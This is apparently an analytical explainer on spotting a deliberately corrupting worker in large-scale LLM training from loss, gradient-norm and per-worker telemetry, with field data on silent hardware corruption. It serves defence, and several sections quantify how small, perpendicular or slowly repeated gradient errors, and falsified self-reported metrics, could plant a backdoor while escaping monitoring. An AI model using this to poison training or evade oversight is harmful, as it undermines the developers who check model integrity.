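# Detecting a corrupting worker from training telemetry and per-worker statistics

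## What does one worker contribute to a training step, and what do operators measure?

Developers train large language models on clusters of thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that work on one model in lockstep. At every step, each machine uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The machines then average their results over the network and all apply the same update. If one machine sends wrong numbers, it therefore changes the model that every other machine goes on training, and the average doesn't show which machine sent them. Engineers know this problem from defective chips, which occasionally compute a wrong value without raising an error. Someone who controls a machine in the cluster could also send wrong numbers on purpose, to degrade the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

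A *worker* is one process that computes part of a training step, usually on one accelerator. A *node* is a physical machine that hosts several workers. A *corrupting worker* deliberately sends wrong results while appearing to run normally. Operators already record many measurements of each run, called *telemetry*, mainly to catch crashes, slow machines and unstable learning. Whether telemetry would expose a corrupting worker depends heavily on where in the step operators take each measurement.

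### From data to checkpoint

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six openly released models, has 375 billion parameters. Its pre-training took 450,000 steps, each on about 34 million tokens (word fragments) of text. The workers split each batch, which contains 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens. If, for example, 512 copies of the model shared the batch, each would get eight sequences.

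Each copy starts with a *forward pass*. It runs its sequences through the network and produces, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. The *loss* scores those predictions. For copy $i$, with $n$ tokens of text, it is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(\text{correct token}_k),$$

so a lower loss means that the model put more probability on what the text really contained. Late in its first phase the K2-Horizon flagship averaged a loss of 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 41% for the right token.

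The *backward pass* then works through the network in reverse to compute the gradient $g_i$, a list with one number per parameter that measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each copy contributes this gradient to the step. All copies hold the same weights but read different text, so even healthy gradients differ, and operators can't check a gradient by looking for an identical one from another copy.

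Next comes the *all-reduce*, the network operation that averages the gradients of all $N$ copies and returns the result to each of them:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i.$$

If one copy adds an error $\delta$ to its gradient, the average shifts by $\delta/N$, and every worker receives the shifted average. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) shows an error spreading this way in a test with two GPUs and a 577-parameter model. The experimenters replaced one value in one GPU's gradient with NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result). After the all-reduce, the other GPU also held the NaN, and its next update wrote it into a parameter. A small finite error spreads the same way but is harder to notice than a NaN, because the result still looks like an ordinary number.

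The training code usually *clips* the averaged gradient before using it. The *gradient norm* $\lVert\bar g\rVert$ is the length of this vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When the norm exceeds a ceiling $c$, the code multiplies the whole vector by $c/\lVert\bar g\rVert$. This shortens the vector without changing its direction, so it limits how far one bad step can move the model but does not remove the error from the gradient. K2-Horizon set the ceiling at 1.0, the default that AMD's *TorchTitan backend configuration reference* lists for the open-source framework TorchTitan. Clipping occurred on only about 1.5% of the flagship's steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

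The *optimizer* turns the clipped gradient into a change of the weights. K2-Horizon used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter,

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.95\,v_{t-1} + 0.05\,\bar g_t^{\,2},$$

and moves the parameter against $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, scaled by the learning rate and with some small corrections. A gradient loses half its weight in $m$ only after about seven steps. A wrong one therefore goes on pushing for a while after the step in which it arrived.

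The job periodically saves a *checkpoint* from which it can restart. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, lists the contents: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The checkpoint for a model of 20 billion parameters was 232 gigabytes. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted most of the older ones over time, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps.

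### How many workers do the same job

So far every worker has held a full copy of the model, an arrangement called *data parallelism*. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so developers also split the model itself. *Tensor parallelism* splits individual weight matrices, so that several workers compute each layer together and exchange partial results inside it. *Pipeline parallelism* gives each worker a run of consecutive layers and passes the intermediate results (*activations*) from one worker to the next. Each split leaves fewer workers whose outputs can be compared. With 4,096 workers and pure data parallelism, every worker has 4,095 peers doing the same job on different text. If each copy is split eight ways by tensor and sixteen ways by pipeline, the number of peers falls to 31. *ARGUS* (2026), a diagnosis system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, compares even simple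 timings only between workers in the same parallel role, and it maintains a routing table to identify them. A wrong activation from a tensor or pipeline worker also corrupts later calculations in its copy of the model, so the whole group contributes a wrong gradient to the all-reduce.

The K2-Horizon flagship split its tensors across the eight GPUs of each node and used no pipeline. It also *sharded* the model, so each worker stored only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state and fetched the rest when needed. In a sharded run, the network operation (a *reduce-scatter*) still computes the same average of all the gradients, but it gives each worker only its own slice of the result. This affects monitoring in two ways. No single worker holds the whole averaged gradient, so the workers must compute its norm from partial sums. And where sharding spans all the data-parallel workers,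 the job has no second copy of the weights to compare against.

### What the telemetry contains

Operators watch the training loss and the gradient norm most closely. PyTorch, the software library beneath many of these systems, averages only the gradients in its standard data-parallel mode and leaves each loss on its own worker, as a reply in Alec-Stashevsky's forum thread *Calculating Training Loss in DDP* explains. Large training frameworks then combine the losses for the log. In NVIDIA's widely used Megatron Bridge, the logging function aggregates the losses and prints a single line from the last worker, according to NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.train_utils*. The same page says the logged gradient norm is calculated after the reduction across GPUs. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the predecessor of K2-Horizon, assesses the stability of its run using loss spikes (sudden rises above the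 recent range), gradient norms and the norm of the parameters. All of these measurements describe the shared model or the combined batch rather than an individual worker.

Some checks run earlier. NVIDIA's *core.distributed.distributed_data_parallel_config* lists two that inspect gradients before the communication step, one for NaN and infinite values and one for unexpectedly large values. Both are off by default in that component, but settings vary across components and vendors. AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference* has the NaN check on loss and gradients switched on and the check for large gradients switched off. Another option checks for a "spiky" loss, which NVIDIA's *bridge.training.config* defines as a loss that exceeds ten times the highest loss in the recent window.

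Operators can also plot per-worker curves. *Training Metric Monitoring and Profiling*, the manual for MindSpore, another training framework, describes a local loss and a local gradient norm for each micro-batch (the portion of data a worker handles at one time). It recommends them for tracing a spike to a layer or a micro-batch. Both metrics are off by default and go only to text logs, so an engineer has to extract the numbers to plot a curve.

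Operators have far richer per-worker data on speed, because one slow worker holds up all the others and idle accelerators cost money. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that fetches tracing data from every GPU in the job and looks for the one that joins each network operation last. Such a tool would not detect a corrupting worker that keeps pace with its peers. Operators also read machine health data such as GPU temperature and network errors, as *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports for the company's clusters.

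Operators measure the model after the update in two ways. The first is *validation loss*, the loss on text held out of training. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese model, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, both describe it or a close equivalent. The second is to compare hashes (short fingerprints) of weight copies that should be identical. NVIDIA's *Training Loop Configuration* lists this check as an option, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, describes it as a routine safeguard.

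| Signal | Who computes it | Before or after averaging | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Each worker on its own data; the job then combines the values | The logged value is combined across workers | Every step in *K2-Horizon*; every 100 steps in AMD's default log |
| Global gradient norm | All workers jointly | After averaging, before clipping | Every step where the job clips; logging follows the log interval |
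| NaN and infinity checks | Each worker for its gradients; some frameworks also check the loss | Before, in the NVIDIA gradient check | Every step when on; defaults vary |
| Large-gradient check | Each worker | Before | Off by default at NVIDIA and AMD |
| Per-worker loss or gradient norm | Each worker | Before | Every micro-batch when on; off by default in MindSpore |
| Validation loss | The workers, running the shared model on held-out text | After; it reflects all earlier updates | Every 1,000 steps in *Manacá-1B*; every 500 for the similar measure in *SLAI T-Rex* |
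| Agreement between replicas | Each copy hashes its own weights | After the update | Periodic in the Laguna runs; no interval set by default at NVIDIA |
| Step time | Each worker's timers | Separate from gradient values | Data from all GPUs every 5–20 seconds in the 100,000-GPU system |
| Hardware counters | Monitoring software on each node | Separate from gradient values | Every few seconds or so at ByteDance |

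The 100-step default comes from AMD's *Monitoring and logging*. Defaults are only a rough guide to practice, because a team that spends months on a run will change many of them. The companies with the largest runs also publish little about their monitoring. The recent reports match the documentation on the main point, that the headline curves come from aggregated numbers.

Logging a metric does not always trigger an immediate response. K2-Horizon logged its loss at every step, but its automatic monitor checked the log only every 30 minutes, each time reading the latest 35 minutes of training loss and no other metric. The T-Rex dashboard had no automatic response. Its developers describe it as an aid for people, who decide whether a spike in the gradient norm deserves investigation. Foreman recounts trial runs of an 80-billion-parameter model in which the gradient norm went to infinity one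 step before the loss did, while the loss still looked flat. The one-step delay hardly matters for a run that is about to collapse, but it shows that the loss can look normal when the gradients are already useless.

### A broken chip and a hostile one

Most of the evidence about wrong gradients in large runs comes from *silent data corruption*, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines as incorrect results from a processor without any hardware indication. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that it can look like harmless numerical noise, but can also cause spikes in the loss and gradient norm or lasting changes in the parameters.

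The same faulty machine can cause subtle symptoms in one run and obvious ones in another. The Laguna developers traced gradient norms of around a million to one machine with faulty arithmetic. It had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the activations passing through it were smaller.

An attacker who controls a worker may pick the size, timing and direction of the error and may keep it inside the range that operators regard as normal. The attacker may also control what the machine reports about itself, because the local NaN check, loss, gradient norm and weight hash are all computed on that machine, and the software that reads the temperature sensor runs there too. Averaged quantities are harder for one worker to falsify alone because honest machines also compute or receive them, but averaging merges the contributions, so these quantities no longer show which worker caused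 an error. Operators must therefore distinguish workers largely by numbers that each worker supplies itself. Timing is a partial exception, because the other workers can observe that a peer arrived late.

This affects how far evidence from hardware faults applies to deliberate corruption. A monitor that misses an accidental error would very probably miss the same error made on purpose. But a monitor with a good record against faults may still miss an attack, because it has only been shown to catch errors that nobody tried to conceal. Unlike a fault, an attack must produce a particular result, so its errors have to be large enough and last long enough to change the finished model.

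### Noticing, attribution and repair

Operators who face a corrupting worker have three tasks. One is *noticing*, which means recognising that something is wrong with the run. The *detection delay* is the number of steps between the first corrupted update and that moment, and every update in between goes into the model. Noticing is difficult because gradient norm and loss can also spike in healthy runs. In the Manacá-1B run, the gradient norm stayed near 0.10 for most of training but jumped several times, once to 24.5, and each jump coincided with a brief loss spike. The developers regarded this as normal, and the run recovered without intervention. Operators soon start to ignore an alarm that fires on every such jump.

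*Attribution* means finding the worker or node responsible. Wan and colleagues observe that when a hardware fault corrupts one gradient, it contaminates the update on every worker, and the combined signal obscures where the corruption began. *Repair* means stopping the corruption and removing its effects, usually through *node exclusion* (swapping the suspected machine for a spare) and *checkpoint rollback* (restarting from an earlier saved state).

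Engineers who handle ordinary failures divide the work in a similar way. *SCOUT* (2026), on locating failures in pre-training, separates checkpointing, diagnosis and restart. Diagnosis there includes both detecting an unhealthy run and finding the component to act on. The existing defences against silent corruption that *TrainSDC* (2026) lists divide similarly. Some infer corruption from aggregate training signals, which helps operators notice it, and some identify faulty devices, which helps them trace it to its source. Others check selected computations or run them twice, which can expose a wrong result before it spreads.

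Rolling back a run and excluding a corrupting worker are separate tasks. The K2-Horizon monitor could return the run to a checkpoint after a loss spike without anyone knowing the cause. This is a sensible response to unstable training, but if a corrupting worker caused the spike, that worker would still be in the job after the restart. Excluding the right node without a rollback stops the corruption but leaves the effects of earlier wrong updates in the weights.

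## How large must one worker's disturbance be before the loss or gradient norm shows it?

Averaging protects the model from small accidents on one machine, and it hides them for the same reason. Take a run with $N$ data-parallel copies of the model. Let $g$ be the average gradient that honest workers would produce, and let one worker add an error $d$ to its own gradient. The job then computes $g' = g + d/N$ and logs the length of $g'$, which follows from

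$$\lVert g'\rVert^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{2\,g\cdot d}{N} + \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{N^2}.$$

The middle term is positive when the error points the same way as the honest gradient, negative when it points the opposite way, and zero when the two are perpendicular. The last term is always positive, but dividing by $N^2$ makes it very small in a large run.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, the honest average $g$ has length 1, and the error is ten times as long. If the error is perpendicular to $g$, the squared length rises from 1 to 1.0001 and the norm rises by 0.005%. If it is aligned with $g$, the norm rises by 1%.

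The perpendicular case is much more common. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so most random errors are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, as are probably most pushes towards a goal that has little to do with the training text. An aligned error is easier to see but does less harm, since it only lengthens the gradient in the direction training was already going.

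| Length of the error (honest average = 1) | 1,000 copies, perpendicular | 1,000 copies, aligned | 32 copies, perpendicular | 32 copies, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.005% | +1% | +4.8% | +31% |
| 100 | +0.5% | +10% | +228% | +313% |
| 1,000 | +41% | +100% | about 31 times as long | about 32 times as long |

$N$ is the number of model copies, not chips, so it falls to 32 in the earlier example of 4,096 workers with split copies. One bad copy is then far more visible in the norm, but also has far more influence on the model.

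Each worker's gradient is much longer than the average gradient, because averaging cancels most of the noise from the workers' different texts. Suppose the average has length 1 and noise still makes up half of its squared length. Averaging 1,000 independent gradients divides the squared length of the noise by 1,000, so each worker's own noise must have a squared length of about 500, or a length of about 22. The perpendicular error of length 10 would raise one worker's own gradient norm from 22.4 to 24.5, or by nearly 10%, while raising the norm of the average by 0.005%.

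This is a good argument for logging norms per worker, which can be done without slowing training much. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained on 4,096 GPUs, with local metrics collected from every worker in nearly six million messages per step. Sending them separately to a dedicated server adds about a tenth of a second to each step, whereas gathering them inside the training loop would have added several seconds. A corrupting worker would still report its own figure, though, and telling it apart from honest workers with unusual text is a separate statistical problem.

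The training loss reacts later than the gradient norm. Workers compute the loss before they exchange gradients, so an error in one step's gradient can't affect the loss until the next step, through the weights. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the error moves the weights by an extra $-\eta d/N$, which changes the loss by roughly $-\eta\,(g\cdot d)/N$. If $d$ is perpendicular to $g$, this term is zero, leaving only a curvature effect that again shrinks as $1/N^2$.

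A software bug at ByteDance first changed the loss and gradient norm by about as little as this arithmetic suggests. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs in which a timing error corrupted a few rows of the table that turns tokens into vectors, but only for rare patterns of tokens. At step 3080, when the error occurred, the loss and gradient norm were identical to those of a correct run. One step later, the losses differed by about 0.00001 and the gradient norms by about 0.0000016, on curves with values between 4 and 5. Nobody could have seen either difference without the correct run for comparison. An alert on the gradient norm did go off in the original run, but the developers then spent five days rerunning the job with different settings and made no progress.

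The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* once had a one-step loss spike from 0.89 to 1.07. *K2-Horizon* puts this at about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which was therefore about 0.012. That usual fluctuation is more than a thousand times the first deviation in the ByteDance run, though the flagship is a different model with a lower loss.

The gradient norm is also a poor guide to how far the weights will move. AdamW scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter whose gradients are usually tiny moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually large. The norm sums the squares of the unscaled gradients, so the large ones dominate it. An error can therefore have a negligible effect on the norm and still be large relative to the usual gradients of the parameters it affects.

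### What clipping bounds

Clipping the averaged gradient limits its total length, but one worker can still account for most of it. If the error in the example is perpendicular to the honest gradient and has length 10,000, the average consists of an honest part of length 1 and an error of length 10. Clipping to a ceiling of 1.0 shrinks both by the same factor, leaving about 0.995 of error and 0.1 of honest gradient, so the other 999 workers lose nine-tenths of their contribution to that step. An operator who logs the norm before clipping would see a value of about 10.

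An error of length 10 causes no such jump, and clipping barely reduces it. Clipping does nothing when the gradient norm is below the clipping threshold, as it was on nearly all of the K2-Horizon flagship's steps. On those steps, an error that kept the norm below the threshold would have reached the optimizer unchanged.

Per-worker clipping would limit how far one worker could shift the average. If the job shortened every worker's gradient to length at most $C$ before averaging, a corrupted gradient could differ from the honest one it replaced by at most $2C$. One worker could then shift the average by at most $2C/N$, however large a vector it sent. With the noise assumed above, $C$ would have to be about 25 to leave most honest gradients unchanged, and a corrupting worker could still shift the average by up to 0.05 per step. A smaller $C$ would reduce this shift but shorten more honest gradients,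 starting with those from unusual text.

A corrupting worker can skip clipping its own gradient, so another machine would have to enforce the limit. That machine would need to see each worker's gradient separately, which common all-reduce methods don't allow because machines pass along partial sums of several workers' gradients.

### Small errors that repeat

The bound $2C/N$ applies to one step, but a large run has hundreds of thousands. If a worker adds the same error $d$ at every step, the errors contribute $T\,d/N$ to the sum of the averaged gradients after $T$ steps. Independent noise of typical length $s$ per step partly cancels, so its sum grows only as $s\sqrt{T}$. Suppose the noise has length 1 per step and the bias $d/N$ has length 0.01. After 10,000 steps, both sums have length 100. After 450,000 steps, the number in the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training, the bias sum has length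 4,500 and the noise sum about 670.

Real training partly counteracts this drift. Once the drift raises the loss on ordinary text, the honest workers' gradients begin to push the weights back, and the weights settle where the two effects balance. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also gradually removes old changes. At the flagship's settings, the standard version of AdamW shrinks the weights by about one part in 100,000 per step, so a drift fades over roughly 100,000 steps.

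But honest workers' gradients don't counteract a change that has no effect on the loss on the training text. Adding a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, may be such a change, because ordinary text rarely or never contains the trigger. How far a real attack could get this way depends on the model and the attacker's goal, and can't be determined from the addition above.

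The gradient norm discards the one piece of information that would make a steady drift easy to find, which is its direction. Suppose that an operator somehow knew the direction of the bias, a vector $u$ of length 1, and logged the projection $g'\cdot u$ at each step. Assume that both this projection and the norm fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.1. A perpendicular bias of 0.01 moves the projection by 0.01 and the norm by only 0.00005. The average of $T$ independent readings has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{T}$, so a shift stands out by five standard deviations after

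$$T = \left(\frac{5\times 0.1}{\text{shift}}\right)^2$$

steps. That is 2,500 steps for the projection and 100 million for the norm, or over 200 times the length of the flagship's run.

Operators don't know the direction of the bias, and guessing one at random doesn't help. In a model with 375 billion parameters, a random direction would typically pick up about one part in 600,000 of the bias. Summing the full gradient vectors over many steps would preserve the drift, but the sum would also contain the persistent drift from learning.

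Operators can get more from the signals they do log by adding up small deviations. A *cumulative-sum test*, long used in industrial quality control, keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k),$$

where $x_t$ is the new reading, $\mu$ its expected value and $k$ a small allowance that pulls the total back to zero when nothing is wrong. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a limit. Take independent, normally distributed readings and a lasting shift of half a standard deviation. A threshold of 4.5 standard deviations on single steps gives one false alarm in about 300,000 steps and needs about 30,000 steps on average to catch the shift. A cumulative-sum test with $k$ at a quarter of a standard deviation and a limit of 20 gives false alarms about as rarely, and catches the same shift in about 80 steps.

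Adding up measurements therefore helps a lot when the shift appears in the signal. In the perpendicular example, the norm moves by only 0.0005 standard deviations, which no method of adding up would detect within a realistic run.

Cumulative tests also need a trustworthy $\mu$, and training doesn't supply one. The loss falls as the model learns and jumps when the data change. When the K2-Horizon flagship moved to its second data mixture, the loss went from an average of 0.88 to 1.10, and a test with a fixed reference would have fired almost at once. The developers' own spike analysis uses a moving reference instead. It scores each step as

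$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},$$

where $y_t$ is the loss, $m_t$ its median over a window covering the last 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ the median distance from that moving median. A score above 5 counts as a spike. This copes well with a falling loss, but a drift slower than the window moves the median along with it and never produces a high score.

A second run can provide a reference for the loss, but it requires extra training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a 550-billion-parameter model with most of its arithmetic in a 4-bit number format. To measure how the lower precision affected the loss, the developers trained branches from three checkpoints in 16-bit precision, each for 74 billion tokens. The loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. The rounding error was present in most layers at every step for months of training, and the developers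 needed separate runs to measure its effect on the loss.

### Why healthy runs spike

A disturbance large enough to show in the loss or gradient norm can be mistaken for a harmless event that has the same effect. Chowdhery and colleagues saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch size during training, reports that they handled the spikes by returning to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the data that had triggered it.

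Unusual data is one cause of spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of a run to sequences with almost no variety, such as one token repeated through the whole context. Duplicated documents in the same run produced 16 small downward spikes per training phase, with no measurable effect on learning. The *BioMatrix* paper (2026), which describes a model trained on text mixed with biological sequences and structures, suggests that occasional batches with large gradients caused the model's spikes. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike showed no meaningful difference on held-out data.

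Data can't fully explain the spikes, however. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon models read identical batches at every step, yet the smaller one had 225 spikes in its final history and the larger one had 30. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and had 403 and 100 spikes. Spikes seem to depend on how a batch interacts with the current weights and optimizer state. Near step 199,555, the K2-Horizon flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the job resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of six later attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within a few steps of it. The run got past that point without a spike only after engineers returned to step 196,000.

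The optimizer can create such a fragile state by itself. AdamW's running average of squared gradients lags when conditions change. In the COPUS experiments, the learning rate rose with the batch size while the running average still reflected the old gradients. The updates were too large for a few steps, and the loss spiked until the average caught up.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a two-parameter model whose loss spikes for a related reason. The loss, $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, forms a curved valley whose floor has curvature $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$. If it starts where the curvature is higher, each step overshoots the floor by more than the last. With $\eta = 0.95$, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the parameters land in a flatter part of the valley and stay there, because the curvature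 is 2.01, just under the limit of 2.11. Nobody yet knows whether spikes in large runs have the same cause.

Rounding is another source. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at deliberately high learning rates. In long runs, the scores that the final layer assigns to possible next tokens gradually drifted away from zero together. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so this drift would be harmless with exact arithmetic. But the gaps between representable 16-bit numbers widen as the numbers grow, so rounding began to erase those differences. Some runs looked healthy for most of training and then deteriorated permanently. Lower precision in the final layer made the failure happen earlier, and 32-bit precision kept the runs stable for as long as they were trained.

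Step 3.5 Flash reports sharp, unrecoverable spikes that came and went unpredictably, and resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them. Simulations pointed to rare extreme values in one 16-bit calculation inside the optimizer, and the spikes stopped after a change to that calculation's number format. Precision isn't always the cause, though. Late in the Nemotron run the loss began to diverge, and switching everything to 16-bit arithmetic did not stop it.

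The largest models have additional causes of spikes. Many are *mixtures of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, reports that spikes consistently occurred alongside extreme values in these expert layers, and that the routing seemed to make those values worse. Rolling back helped only until the spikes returned. Two other remedies worked, but the paper does not fully explain why.

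This variety makes it hard to recognise a corrupting worker from the shape of a spike. Spikes that come back when the job repeats the same steps have a benign explanation in K2-Horizon, but a corrupting worker still in the job could also produce them. Spikes that vanish on a second attempt suggest an intermittently faulty chip, but in Step 3.5 Flash they came from a rounding problem. Some of the hardware faults that Altenbernd and Wiesner injected caused small loss spikes that they could not distinguish from normal training.

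### How often they spike

The most detailed public record of spikes comes from the K2-Horizon team, which applied its score to every step of all six pre-training runs. An episode begins when the score passes 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. The team separately counted discarded branches, which are the steps thrown away when a run returns to an earlier checkpoint.

| *K2-Horizon* run | Steps | Episodes in the final history | Average steps per episode | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
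|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 9,200 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 4,900 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 2,700 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 11,000 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 36,700 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 2,500 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 3,400 | 38 | 11 |

Most of the flagship's spikes were short. In the first phase, half lasted four steps or fewer. The median spike peaked at a score of about 17 and the largest at about 950. The gradient norm was almost useless for predicting spikes in advance. A rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm over the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable predictive value. The developers think even the late rise may be the start of the spike itself.

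Other teams report far fewer spikes. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens "with zero loss spike" and credits a modified optimizer. The Step 3.5 Flash team plotted its pre-training loss at every step, without smoothing, and found one isolated spike. These counts aren't directly comparable with those in the K2-Horizon table, because a spike noticeable on a plot is much larger than five times the usual fluctuation. Developers with an unusually smooth curve also have more reason to publish it. Still, definitions alone can't explain the difference between one or no spikes and several hundred, and improved training methods very probably account for part of it.

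However, the loss can stay smooth while something is wrong with the model. Step 3.5 Flash reports tests in which the outputs of one or two experts in the deepest layers grew explosively while the loss barely moved. The developers noticed this ordinary training problem, which nobody was trying to hide, because they also tracked the ratio of the largest expert output to the median.

### What an alarm is worth

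Operators set alarm thresholds according to how disruptive the response would be. The K2-Horizon monitor restarted the flagship's training from a checkpoint only if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. A looser test that only notified staff required five steps above 0.95 with one above 0.99. Late in the first phase, when the loss averaged 0.88, a typical spike of four steps or fewer would have been too short for either test. To trigger a restart, a corrupting worker would have had to raise the loss by about 10% for ten steps in a row and by about 36% in at least one step.

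Some teams now automate more of the response. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Ling team skips the update when it detects a spike and feeds the data back in later. DeepSeek's system rolls back a short way and temporarily changes the routing. Skipping the update works if a strange batch caused the high loss. But if a bad gradient caused it, the damage entered the weights at least one step earlier, so the job skips the wrong update.

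Google could tolerate many more alarms when it trained *Gemini 2.5* (2025), because its first response was only to rerun the suspicious step and compare the results. The system replayed about 0.25% of steps on suspicion of silent data corruption, and 6% of those replays involved real hardware corruption. That is one real case in about 6,700 steps, with roughly 16 false alarms for each. This rate is acceptable when an alarm means repeating one step, but it would be impractical if each alarm took five days of expert time, as in the ByteDance case. The 6% covers only corruption that made some metric look suspicious, so it doesn't measure how much passed unnoticed.

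How much should a spike raise the suspicion of an attack? The answer depends mostly on how common spikes are in clean runs. All the numbers in the following example are assumptions. Let an attack cause a visible spike half the time, on top of whatever spikes the run would have had anyway. If 90% of clean runs spike, the share of attacked runs with at least one spike is

$$1 - (1-0.9)(1-0.5) = 0.95,$$

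and seeing a spike multiplies the odds of an attack by $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.06. If only 5% of clean runs spike, the share of attacked runs with a spike is 0.525, and the odds go up by a factor of 10.5. Suppose also that one run in 1,000 is under attack. Then a spike raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.106% in the first setting and to about 1% in the second.

The final history of the K2-Horizon flagship alone has 154 spikes, so an operator of a run like it can't detect an attack by checking whether a spike occurred. An attack that added ten spikes would not stand out in the total either, because even if spikes arrived independently at a known rate, the count would vary by about 12 from chance. The rate also isn't known in advance, since it differed by a factor of more than seven between two K2-Horizon models with the same data.

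A team with a very stable run sees few enough spikes to investigate each one, which helps against clumsy attacks. But the assumed 50% chance that an attack causes a spike is too high for an attacker who deliberately keeps errors small. If only 5% of attacks cause one, a spike in the stable setting roughly doubles the odds of an attack, and a run without spikes lowers them by just 5%.

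## How often have these curves revealed silent hardware corruption?

The best field evidence on how much the loss and gradient norm curves reveal comes from training runs on thousands of accelerators where faulty chips produced wrong numbers. Some operators have caught these errors by methods that don't depend on the curves, and in most of those incidents training had continued without a visible failure.

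Silent corruption is rare on any one chip, but large clusters encounter it routinely. Google's engineers expected it to affect training of the first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026). Meta's figure covers only corruption that interrupted the job, so it doesn't show how much more went unnoticed.

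### ByteDance's 18 incidents

The best count so far comes from ByteDance, which searched its production jobs for wrong results instead of waiting for symptoms. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the company's detection system, AEGIS, identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Only three incidents led to observable training failures, such as a NaN loss.

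This works out to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a 10,000-GPU job, which fits Google's estimate well. An operator relying on visible failures would have found one about every seven weeks.

AEGIS found the other incidents by checking individual calculations. One of its checks relies on an identity of matrix multiplication,

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}),$$

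where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Adding up each row of the product $AB$ must give the same numbers as multiplying $A$ by the row sums of $B$. These *checksums* cost far less than the multiplication itself. If the two sides differ by more than rounding can explain, AEGIS repeats the suspicious part of the calculation and compares the results bit by bit.

The other check compares calculations that the job already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. On a healthy GPU with deterministic settings, both calculations give the same bits. AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of each and reports any mismatch. This comparison found 12 of the incidents, and the checksums and a related warning system found six. In one case, a single bit of a stored number had changed between the forward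 and backward passes. One wrong number rarely shows in a loss averaged over millions of tokens, unless the number is enormous.

The figure of three in 18 includes only training failures, but an error can disturb the curves without causing a failure. Lei and colleagues show an incident, in a job with about 10,000 GPUs, that caused pronounced spikes in both the loss and the gradient norm. More than three incidents may therefore have left a trace that an attentive engineer could have seen.

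AEGIS also shortened the incidents, because operators could restart from a checkpoint without the faulty GPU after a confirmed report. All the faults it confirmed were permanent defects that recurred on the same GPU, at intervals ranging from seconds to days. Some of the 15 silent incidents might have become visible in the curves if those GPUs had stayed in the job for another month.

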